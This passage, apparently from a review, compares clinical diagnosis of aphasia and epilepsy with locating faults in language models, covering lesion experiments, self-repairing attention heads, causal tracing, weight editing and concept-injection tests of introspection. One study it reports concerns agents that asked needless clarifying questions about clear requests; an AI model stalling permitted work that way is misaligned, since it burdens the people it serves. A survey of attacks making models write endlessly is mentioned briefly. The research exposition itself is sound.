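Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | Human speech | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

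Human symptoms also tend to occur together. In a smaller set of samples that speech-language experts labelled, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model samples did. Doctors can use these combinations to narrow down where the damage is, so their absence in models removes a useful source of evidence.

Undamaged models have many of the same symptoms. In the longer answers, the group of symptoms that includes loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic had an average rate of 33.4 per cent in damaged models and 32.3 per cent in undamaged ones. This is partly because the researchers made the models choose the most probable token every time. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) notes that base models, which have had no training as chatbots, loop under this setting even when undamaged. A loop is therefore weak evidence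 of damage. Symptoms such as false starts are better evidence, because although their average rate was only 1.3 per cent in damaged models, it rounds to zero in undamaged ones.

### From the symptom back to the component

Suppose an engineer knows that a model has damage in either a feed-forward block or an attention block, and considers the two equally likely. The model then gives an answer with at least one symptom. In the experiment, this happened in 59.4 per cent of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8 per cent after attention damage. So

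P(feed-forward | symptom) = 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.568) ≈ 51%.

The symptom has changed the probability by about one percentage point. An answer with no symptoms would lower it to about 48 per cent.

Knowing which symptom appeared is more informative than knowing only that one did. Unclear meaning showed the largest difference, about 2.7 percentage points. Its overall rate was 14.4 per cent, so seeing it would raise the probability of feed-forward damage to roughly 55 per cent.

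An engineer could also use all 21 symptoms together, as a doctor uses the whole course of a seizure. In an appendix, Roll and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to tell feed-forward from attention damage. Each classifier received the symptom profile of a lesion condition, averaged over the prompts, which gave it far more information than a single answer would. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two kinds of damage. Guessing scores 50 per cent on this measure.

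| What the classifier had not seen in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model | 55.3% |
| The model family | 55.0% |
| The severity of the damage | 57.1% |

The full profile therefore adds little. If a classifier is equally good at recognising both kinds of damage, 55 per cent accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, compared with an odds ratio of 2.4 for the stomach aura and the temporal lobe. The engineer would also learn only which half of a layer to suspect, not which layer. The researchers conclude that the profile is not "a reliable per-condition diagnostic".

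This is compatible with the very small P value. The experiment compared hundreds of matched conditions, which is enough to establish a small average difference, but an engineer with a faulty model has only one case. Similarly, average heights in two towns can differ measurably even though one person's height is almost useless for guessing which town they come from.

Better symptoms might give better results. Clinicians designed these for people, and several of them barely occur in models. The 20 prompts were also the same for every lesion, whereas an engineer could choose questions that separate the remaining candidates. But this appendix is the most direct test of the clinician's step in these experiments, because the classifiers had to infer the damaged component from the model's outputs alone. (The NeuroCogMap detector, by contrast, read the model's internal activity.)

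### Searching for lesions that imitate a syndrome

Two other teams chose their lesions to imitate human aphasia and got text that looked more like it. Both focused on two classical types: Broca's aphasia, in which people speak haltingly and drop much of the grammar, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which people speak fluently but make little sense.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of two models on transcripts of speech from patients with each type of aphasia and recorded which components the training affected most. They then damaged the highest-ranked components and gave the models a text version of a standard clinical test. Scores fell in a more systematic and aphasia-like way than after random lesions of the same size. The link between components and syndromes was more localised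 in the mixture-of-experts model than in the ordinary one, although the researchers say it is unclear how much of such localisation comes from the router.

This method does go from a symptom to a list of components, but it needs hundreds of examples of the symptom and a round of training. The team also did not test whether it could find damage that somebody else had caused.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a direct search for the attention heads whose loss makes a model's output resemble a target type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish normal speech, three groups of aphasia, and the gibberish that broken models produce. They switched off a model's attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how aphasic the output became. They then switched off more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type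 a probability above 50 per cent. Finally, they restored every head they could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with 90 per cent of the classifier's labels.

The search shows that certain heads can produce a symptom when they fail together. A different set might produce it too, so an engineer could not identify the right set from the symptom alone. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlap considerably, so even an engineer who correctly distinguished Broca-like from Wernicke-like text would have many of the same heads to check.

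Roll and colleagues accept that some lesions resemble some human aphasias, and they found a few resemblances themselves. Only one, between damage to the key matrices and anomic aphasia (mainly a difficulty finding words), remained after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They object that a match to a broad type can hide large differences in individual symptoms.

### BLUM: locating a model's errors in the human brain

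*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) presents the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM). BLUM infers the location of damage from errors alone, but the locations it predicts are in the human brain.

They began with stroke patients, of whom 214 had named pictures and 184 had completed sentences. They sorted the patients' mistakes into six types. Calling a sheep a "goat" is a semantic error, for example, and calling it a "sheeb" is a phonemic one. For each of 24 regions in the left hemisphere, they fitted a formula that uses the proportion of each type of error to estimate how much of the region the stroke destroyed. They tested each formula on patients whose data had not been used to fit it.

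Picture-naming errors best predicted damage to a bundle of fibres called the superior longitudinal fasciculus, where they explained 26 per cent of the variation. Predicting symptoms from damage seems to work better, since the paper cites studies in which the location of the damage explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the severity of aphasia. So even in people, errors on one test are only a rough guide to where the damage is.

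The team then damaged a 13-billion-parameter model that can process images. They picked one of its 40 layers at a time and multiplied some of the weights by random amounts:

w′ = w(1 + ε),

where *ε* is a random number centred on zero. The damaged model took the same tests as the patients, and the formulas turned its errors into a predicted brain lesion.

To check a predicted lesion, the team averaged the real lesions of the five patients whose errors most resembled the model's and measured how well the average matched the prediction. They repeated this with five patients chosen at random. The similar patients gave the better match in 67.1 per cent of the 1,987 picture-naming conditions and 68.3 per cent of the 2,228 sentence-completion conditions.

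These percentages are the share of cases in which BLUM beat a random comparison, not the share in which it found the damage. By chance, it would do so about 50 per cent of the time. The average improvement was also small, with the correlation rising by 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

The check is also partly circular, because the formulas linking errors to lesions were derived from these same patients. Any set of errors like theirs, even an invented one, should tend to produce a lesion like theirs. The result therefore confirms that the human map has some validity and that the damaged model's errors fall within the human range, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model works. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the model's apparent division between semantic and phonemic damage may come from the human data. Two of them have ownership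 interests in companies that hold patents on the technology.

The main difficulty for an engineer is that a predicted lesion in the left temporal lobe does not indicate which of the model's 40 layers to inspect. The paper leaves any mapping onto those layers for later work and proposes to start by matching patients' errors to damaged versions of the model. The team could run a more direct test with its existing data by trying to predict the damaged layer from the errors, since it knows which layer it damaged in every condition.

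The errors varied with the depth of the damage, which is some reason to think this could work. Semantic errors were most common after damage to layers 8 to 20, and damage to the first five layers had little effect. But other studies found different patterns. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2026) also gave damaged models a picture-naming test and traced semantic errors to the middle layers, but in their models damage to the early layers stopped the answers altogether. In the small text models that Roll and colleagues studied, damage to the early layers affected both grammar and meaning. The studies used different models and ways of causing damage, and nobody can yet say which of these differences matters, so an engineer could not safely assume that any of the three patterns holds for a new model.

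### Damage without symptoms

Damage to larger models often produces no symptoms to guide an engineer. When Roll and colleagues moved to a model with seven billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and they had to damage several layers at once to see an effect. The contrast between components was then much stronger than in the small models. With a quarter of the weights removed, gate damage caused loops in 41 per cent of answers and key damage in 2 per cent. A loop would be strong evidence of gate damage if those were the only two possibilities, but this was a small check with few conditions, and the damage was extensive.

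Jeong's Model Medicine proposal includes an example of the same silence in a smaller model. Its main working tool, Neural MRI, is an open-source program that combines several existing methods for examining a model, each named after a hospital scan. One scan shows the network's layout and another summarises its weights. The rest record its activity on a prompt, trace which components affect the answer, and flag unusual values.

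In the first of Jeong's four cases, Neural MRI scanned Gemma-2-2B to establish what a healthy model looks like. The second compared it with a Llama and a Qwen model of similar size. Llama relied heavily on its first feed-forward blocks and Qwen on attention, while Gemma spread its processing across its layers. Jeong concludes that there is no universal standard of health, because whichever model serves as the reference, the others look abnormal.

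The third case therefore compared Gemma with itself. Ten components were each zeroed, doubled and replaced with their average activity, one change at a time, while the model completed "The capital of France is". None of the 30 changes altered its most probable next word, so this prompt would not have revealed a fault in any of those components.

The fourth case repeated the test on six models, an original and an instruction-tuned version from each family. (Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.)

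| Family | Changed answers, original | Changed answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 of 30 | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Removing the first feed-forward block in Llama was catastrophic both before and after tuning, as was removing the first attention block in Qwen. Jeong argues that a scan of the original model can therefore predict where it will be fragile and how tuning will affect it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from the same six models that support it, and the damage tests used a single prompt. The two versions of Gemma are also not quite comparable, because the original model's stable answer was "a", the start of some generic phrase, and only the tuned version answered "Paris".

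All four cases start from a healthy model rather than a failure with an unknown cause. Jeong states that Neural MRI "cannot diagnose a model", since a diagnosis would also need information about the model's behaviour, its instructions and how it has changed over time. Neural MRI is the first of five layers of assessment that the proposal sets out for diagnosis. The second is a test of a model's behavioural "temperament", which Jeong has not validated beyond early cases, and the other three exist only as concepts. Neural MRI handles models of up to about eight billion parameters and has no established normal ranges to compare them with.

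### Lost function and added activity

Most of these experiments remove or scramble part of a model, which makes them more like a stroke than a seizure. A stroke that destroys part of the visual cortex leaves a blind area in the field of view, while a seizure in the same tissue can produce flashing lights. These symptoms are nearly opposite, and a map based only on stroke symptoms would not include the flashing lights.

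The distinction is imperfect, because abnormal firing can also stop an area from doing its normal work. Still, auras come mainly from added activity, which is why surgeons can reproduce some of them with electrical current. The closest equivalent in a language model is forced activation, in which researchers add activity to a working model and observe the output.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used this approach alongside its lesions. The researchers had a model read transcripts from people with one type of aphasia and from people without aphasia, and averaged the residual stream over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction:

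v = (average for aphasic speech) − (average for normal speech).

They then added a multiple of *v* to the stream of an undamaged model at one layer as it wrote. When they added the direction for Wernicke's aphasia to Qwen3.5-9B, it told the story of Cinderella in fluent but irrelevant sentences. Removing attention heads from another model, Llama-2-7B-chat, had made its version of the story fragmented and incoherent, as in Broca's aphasia.

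Lesions and added activity could both produce aphasia-like text, so an engineer could not tell from the text alone whether part of the model had stopped working or was too active. The engineer would need to restore a component in the first case and suppress it in the second. Added activity had more consistent effects across tasks than lesions did. If that holds more widely, testing a fault on many tasks might help distinguish the two.

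### Repetition neurons

*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), an older study, tested forced activation against a proper control. It examined why models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 texts with loops from each of four models. For every neuron, they compared average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with the average over the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons with the largest increase repetition neurons. Most were in the last layer, with a second group near the middle of the network.

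They then took texts without loops and, from the 51st token on, added a fixed amount to the activity of these neurons. The more neurons they activated, the more often the model began to loop. Sometimes the effect was delayed. In one example, a model writing about kitchen sinks finished its current sentence normally, then started copying sentences it had written before the intervention.

As a control, Hiraoka and Inui activated randomly chosen neurons. This caused fewer loops than activating the repetition neurons, but still many. They suggest that a general instability in the model's internal state can also cause loops. In terms of Bayes' rule, the control estimates the probability of the symptom when the cause is elsewhere. That probability is high enough to make a loop weak evidence that the fault is in the repetition neurons.

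Switching off the repetition neurons reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and left the writing grammatical. The researchers estimate that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the problem, but they do not identify the cause of the rest.

Later studies traced loops to larger mechanisms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks that make models write endlessly, and conclude that loops do not come from a single faulty component. Doan and colleagues (2025) found that repetition neurons often respond to signals from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. Yao and colleagues (2025) found features that represent repetition. Both mechanisms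 have ordinary uses, since a model needs to copy names and follow patterns.

Two other results in the survey help explain why so many disturbances end in a loop. Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that models fall back on repeating earlier text when they are uncertain how to continue, and Xu and colleagues (2022) found that each repetition makes the next one more likely. A fault almost anywhere in a model could create the initial uncertainty, and the copying mechanism would then sustain the loop by itself. A loop is similar to the forced turn of the head in epilepsy, which can follow from seizures that start in many different parts of the brain. The text just before the loop is probably a better clue to the source of the fault than the loop itself.

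## Why the part that shows a fault may not be the part to repair

An engineer who finds an abnormal component in a misbehaving model still has to decide what to repair. Epilepsy surgeons have the same problem, because the symptomatogenic zone, which produces the aura, can differ from the epileptogenic zone, which they need to remove.

### One error and many abnormal components

The residual stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Suppose a fault in layer 5 adds an unwanted vector *e*. Every later layer then receives a stream that contains *e*. Each layer works out its own contribution from the stream, so those contributions change as well. After layer ℓ the total disturbance is

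d_ℓ = e + Δu₆ + … + Δu_ℓ,

where Δu_j is the change in what layer j adds. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, one faulty head in layer 5 alters the input to all 864 heads in the 27 layers after it. None of those heads is broken, but many will look abnormal if an engineer compares their activity with a healthy run.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that attention can also carry the disturbance to later tokens. If the disturbance changes which token the model produces, the wrong token becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied this spread by flipping bits in three open models to imitate hardware faults. The models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt or producing the first token. Operations that shorten a vector amplified errors, while operations that lengthen it reduced them.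 The early layers also partly corrected errors.

The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to where it began. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance grew rapidly over the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers, so the largest abnormality came well after the source. A disturbance can also shrink almost completely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes rotating a part of the residual stream closely tied to the next-word prediction by about 102 degrees at an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within two degrees of its original direction in all seven ordinary models tested. Recovery was weaker in some mixture-of-experts models, and on more varied prompts one of them was still about 30 degrees off. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also reports that an added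 vector fades exponentially over later layers. An engineer who examined only the late layers could therefore miss a fault, although a fault that fades this thoroughly may also do little harm.

Components on the same route can each seem fully responsible for an effect. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a component u that feeds v, which feeds the output. If a change passes through both, testing either one alone attributes the whole effect to it, so adding the two results counts the same effect twice.

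One remedy is to look for the first layer, in order of processing, whose activity leaves its normal range. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, that could use this approach. They gave it image-processing models, some with a planted fault such as a reversed filter or a set of weights stored in the wrong order. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. It made a successful repair in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong.

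Finding the fault was nearly enough to repair it here because the researchers had chosen faults that an edit could undo. But when they shuffled a layer's input channels, the agent could find the layer but could not reliably work out the original order. The first fault could also mask a later one, since everything after the first was already abnormal. In a model with no reliable record of normal activity at each layer, the agent reported that small faults were absent until the researchers supplied that record.

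### Backup heads in a name-picking circuit

Ablation, or removing a component, should help distinguish the faulty component from the ones it disturbs, but other components can make up for the missing one. The best-studied example of this self-repair is in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, help write that name into the output.

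Researchers measure the model's preference by the answer margin, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name movers lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate, and their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual output to stop them from compensating, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

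A simplified case shows why this misleads an engineer. Suppose a main head normally supplies one unit of evidence for the right answer, and a backup head makes up any shortfall.

| Heads removed | From the main head | From the backup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was involved. Self-repair may be one reason removing a single matrix from a seven-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms in the lesion experiments.

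### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues published a method for finding such backups in July 2026. Conditional co-ablation measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after the main heads are gone:

score = (effect with the main heads removed) − (effect in the intact model).

In the simplified case, the backup scores 1 − 0 = 1. A head scores 0 if it is irrelevant and has no effect in either condition, or if it is equally important in both. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

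In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67 per cent of the time. The 94 per cent ranking still placed some other heads among the backups, which is hard to avoid when only eight of the 141 candidates are backups.

The backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to any damage of this size. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. Removing these sets gave a success rate of 40 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

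The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The researchers ran 12 further tests on other groups of heads, and the scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires someone to specify the main heads first, so it can only complete a diagnosis that has already begun.

### Compensation that was there before the damage

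*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of this apparent repair comes from components that always oppose the main one, in proportion to its signal, rather than from a reaction to damage. Ablating the main component weakens its signal, so the opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. The October paper calls the opposing components counterweights.

The researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of doses, written λ. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activity for the statement, −1 is its activity for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them the contribution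 followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ.

Here *b* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the connection. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and γ is −1. At the normal dose the component contributes −0.8, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.2. Someone who saw only these two points might conclude that the component had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, although it followed the same rule at both doses. Of the 68 components, 52 were counterweights with a negative γ, and the other 16 reinforced the main signal.

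The usual ways of ablating a component make this harder to see because they deliver an uncontrolled dose. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. The halfway value, 2, carries no information about the answer. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which removes the evidence for "true" but also pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement would. Two studies that report switching a component off may therefore have used quite different doses, and so observed different amounts of repair.

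In the name-picking circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers. But Ahmad and colleagues ran their main tests on one task with one-word answers, and the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Their claim that self-repair has a single explanation needs support from other tasks. Until then, an engineer would do well to test a suspect component at several doses, since one all-or-nothing ablation measures the rest of the network's response as well as the component's own role.

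### Causal tracing, step by step

Causal tracing, the method behind the Space Needle experiment described earlier, avoids removing components from a working model. Researchers first run the model normally and save its activity. They run it again with noise added to the subject, then repeat the noisy run with the saved activity put back at one layer and token at a time. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, score each location by the share of the lost probability that comes back, averaged over many facts:

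100 × (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_normal − P_noisy).

If the probabilities are 0.80 in the normal run, 0.10 in the noisy run and 0.45 after restoration, the score is 50 per cent.

Restoring a single attention or feed-forward block has little effect, so researchers usually restore ten neighbouring layers at once. That is nearly a third of a 32-layer model, which limits how precisely the method can locate anything. A high score shows only that restoring activity at that location was enough to bring back the answer. The fact may be stored elsewhere, or in several places.

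The layer that a trace identifies can depend on how the prompt phrases the fact. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location through the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. The trace peaked at layer 16 when the prompt said the tower was "in the middle of" a city, at layer 12 when it said "You can find" the tower there, and at layer 20 when it called the tower the city's most iconic structure. The peak for the Space Needle's location moved between layers 18 and 14 as the phrasing changed. These were exploratory tests on a few facts, and the peaks for each fact tended to fall in a similar region. Tracing may therefore be reasonable for finding a region of the network but poor for identifying a single layer.

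More general knowledge, such as a rule, can be spread across more of a model's layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J-6B, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule were traced to layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of it to layers 13 to 15. Repairing only the earlier layers might correct the formula but leave the instances wrong.

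### Where an edit works

Researchers who wanted to correct facts in a model used tracing to choose which layer to change. One widely used method, ROME, treats a feed-forward matrix *W* as a memory. The activity for a subject acts as a key *k*, and multiplying it by the matrix gives a value *v* that carries the associated fact. An edit adds a small change Δ so that the same key gives a new value:

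(W + Δ)k ≈ v*.

According to Benz and colleagues' summary, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where edits worked best was largely unrelated to the one that tracing identified. The natural assumption had been that the traced layer would be the best one to edit.

Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL at layer 17 so that it would say Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the model's ten leading candidates appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the leading candidate by layer 24. The edit seems to have put a new answer into the stream early and bypassed the process that normally produces the old one. An edit of that kind could work at many layers, including layers that play no special part in recalling the original fact.

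*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that ROME performs only slightly worse without its localisation step. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that such edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behaviour was encoded at the edited location. Successful epilepsy surgery has a similar weakness as evidence of where seizures begin.

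More recent results are mixed. Park and Jo examined two diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. In LLaDA, the layers with high tracing scores were also where edits worked best (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. The tracing was probably sound, because two other ways of locating facts in Dream matched its results almost perfectly, but edits worked across a much wider range of layers than tracing picked out. A low correlation can therefore mean that many layers are good places for a repair, and the traced layers may well be among them.

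Tracing was more useful in models that process speech. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that the layers and words with the strongest tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes an explanation for some of the disagreement. Factual knowledge depends mostly on feed-forward blocks, whose circuits stay largely in place during further training. Skills that depend on attention can move to other components, so a map made before a repair may be out of date when training ends.

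Even the right location does not guarantee a successful repair. When Park and Jo edited LLaDA at its best layers, 92 per cent of the edits succeeded for new answers one token long, but only 27 per cent succeeded for those four tokens long. They calculated each edit with all the answer's tokens blank, and the edits often failed once the model had filled in some of them. Including partly filled answers in the calculation raised the success rate for four tokens to 73 per cent, with the same layers and the same rule for changing the weights.

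### Retraining only the located layers

Facts are a narrow kind of target for repair. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried to repair a behaviour. They gave small AI agents simple requests, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and the agents often asked which draft the user meant even when only one was addressed to Sam. A rule-based program stood in for a human supervisor and marked each needless question. The researchers considered 13 model families and found five suitable for the study, because these sometimes asked about clear requests and sometimes acted on them.

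In each of the five model families, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separated asking from acting. Shifting the activity along it at a single layer turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions into actions. Random directions changed almost nothing, but the researchers tested them only with a smaller shift. A shift of that size along the real direction changed 12 to 20 per cent of cases in four families and 75 per cent in the fifth, Phi-4. The best layer was 55 to 81 per cent of the way through the network, depending on the model, so finding it in one model did not show where it would be in another.

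In four of the five families, the models' internal activity represented a clear request as clear even when they went on to ask about it. Changing this representation in two of those families had almost no effect on the decision to ask. The fault seemed to lie in how the decision used the information, rather than in the models' ability to recognise a clear request, which would have been the most obvious thing to repair.

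They then compared two permanent repairs, using the same corrections as training data. One changed only the layers around the located site, and the other could change every layer. To pass, a repair had to cut both needless questions and the supervisor's workload by at least half, preserve general ability, and not make the model much less likely to ask when a request was ambiguous.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
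|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 runs | passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

The confined repair was clearly better in one family, and retraining every layer was the safer choice in the other four. In Gemma, locating the fault was not enough to repair it permanently. A temporary correction at the located layer, applied only when the model was about to ask a needless question, reduced the supervisor's workload by 63 per cent. Permanent retraining around the same layer stopped the model from asking any questions, even when it needed to. Further tests suggested that the band of retrained layers was too narrow. With three layers, Gemma could not learn the corrections, and with eight to 12 it learned never to ask. It learned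 to distinguish clear requests from ambiguous ones only with 18 of its 26 layers, while Qwen needed only eight of its 36.

Zavattari and colleagues tried two rules for predicting which repair to use. The first used the overlap between the asking direction and a general direction for producing questions. It predicted that the confined repair would win in OLMo-3, but the other repair did better. The second used the located layer's depth in the network. The two rules made conflicting predictions for Phi-4, and both were wrong. The researchers had set limits on revising the rules, so they did not fit a third to the same five families. For now, an engineer has to try both repairs and compare them.

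Sometimes no part of the model needs repair. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study a different fault, in which three models often repeated a question after the user had answered it. The program that ran the models was not showing them their own earlier question. When the researchers corrected this, the fault disappeared in both models they retested. Retraining all the layers of Qwen to fix the needless questions later brought the repeated questions back, but this time the cause was in the model's weights rather than the program.

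Asiaee separates three questions that these experiments conflate: which components carry a behaviour, whether copying their activity reproduces it, and whether training them can produce it. Asiaee trained a small model, Pythia-410M, on specialist tasks, then copied activity from the trained version into the original. On two of three tasks, copying just five components recovered over 90 per cent of the improvement gained by copying every tested component. But when Asiaee trained small add-on modules at chosen sites, with equal numbers of adjustable weights, their performance depended on more than their location. A trained component has to learn to produce the right activity from its own input, a step that copying skips.

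### Trying a repair before choosing it

Engineers can test for these problems far more thoroughly than surgeons can, because they can record all of a model's activity and try each change on a copy. Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from their models' choice of tokens, so the same prompt always gave the same answer and any difference came from the fault they had introduced. Gong and colleagues could search 5,000 sets of heads for a fair control, and an ordinary processor is enough to reproduce their main experiments.

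The number of possible combinations still limits this approach. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 487,344 different sets of three. The name-picking circuit has three main heads and eight backups, and there are more than nine quadrillion possible sets of 11. Nobody could try them all, even in a model this small. Conditional co-ablation needs only 284 measurements because it starts from the three main heads. Any clue that narrows the search at the start, such as a symptom, saves far more work when engineers have to test combinations than when they can test components one at a time.

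Choosing where to edit is more manageable. Park and Jo picked the layers by testing edits rather than relying on the trace. They tried every block of four consecutive layers on 500 facts, scored each block by how often the edit worked and how well it carried over to rephrased prompts, and kept the best one.

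## Whether a model can report its own internal disturbance

Anyone reading the model's text could see all the symptoms in the experiments so far, such as loops, wrong facts and needless questions. The equivalent of an aura would be the model's own report of a disturbance inside it, which would give engineers another source of evidence about where a fault lies.

A model's report could help locate a fault without naming the faulty component. The woman whose painful aura came from her right insula told her doctors only what she felt and on which side of her body, and they worked out the possible sources. A model's report could help in the same way if disturbing different components produced different descriptions, reliably enough for someone to map the descriptions to the components. If a model only ever reported that "something is wrong", an engineer would know there was a fault but not where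 to look.

### Concept injection

To check a model's report, researchers have to know what is happening inside the model, so they cause the disturbance themselves. The standard method is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025 and describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 words. For "dust", the model read "Tell me about dust", and Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the answer began. Subtracting the average for other words left a vector that stood for dust:

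v = h(dust) − average of h(other words).

The model then read a prompt explaining that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials. The prompt asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On the injection trials, Lindsey added a multiple of the vector to the stream at one layer,

h′ = h + αv,

from just before the question to the end of the answer. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the model could not find the answer by reading it.

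Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and name the right concept. The order matters because the vector makes the model more likely to write "dust". A model that wrote about dust first and then reported an injected thought could only be inferring the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. They never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so a "yes" from these models is good evidence of an injection. Even if the true false alarm rate were 3 per cent, roughly the highest rate consistent with no false alarms in 100 trials, a "yes" would be about 7 times as likely with an injection as without one. A "no" is weak evidence that there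 was no injection, since the models missed most of them.

In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths the concept dominated the answer, and at still higher strengths the text became garbled. The model detected random vectors only when they were much larger than concept vectors, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials.

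Lindsey warns that the descriptive details in a successful answer, such as a thought seeming too intense or out of place, may be invented. This is a problem for the comparison with auras, because clinicians rely on patients' descriptions of what a sensation is like. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without warning it about possible interference, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. People with epilepsy notice their auras without such a warning.

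### Finding the disturbed sentence

Yes-or-no questions can make a model seem more aware than it is. *Detecting the Disturbance* describes tests in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers then injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's preference for "yes" rose by almost exactly as much as before, so the vectors were pushing it towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase, so this bias does not explain the 20 per cent.

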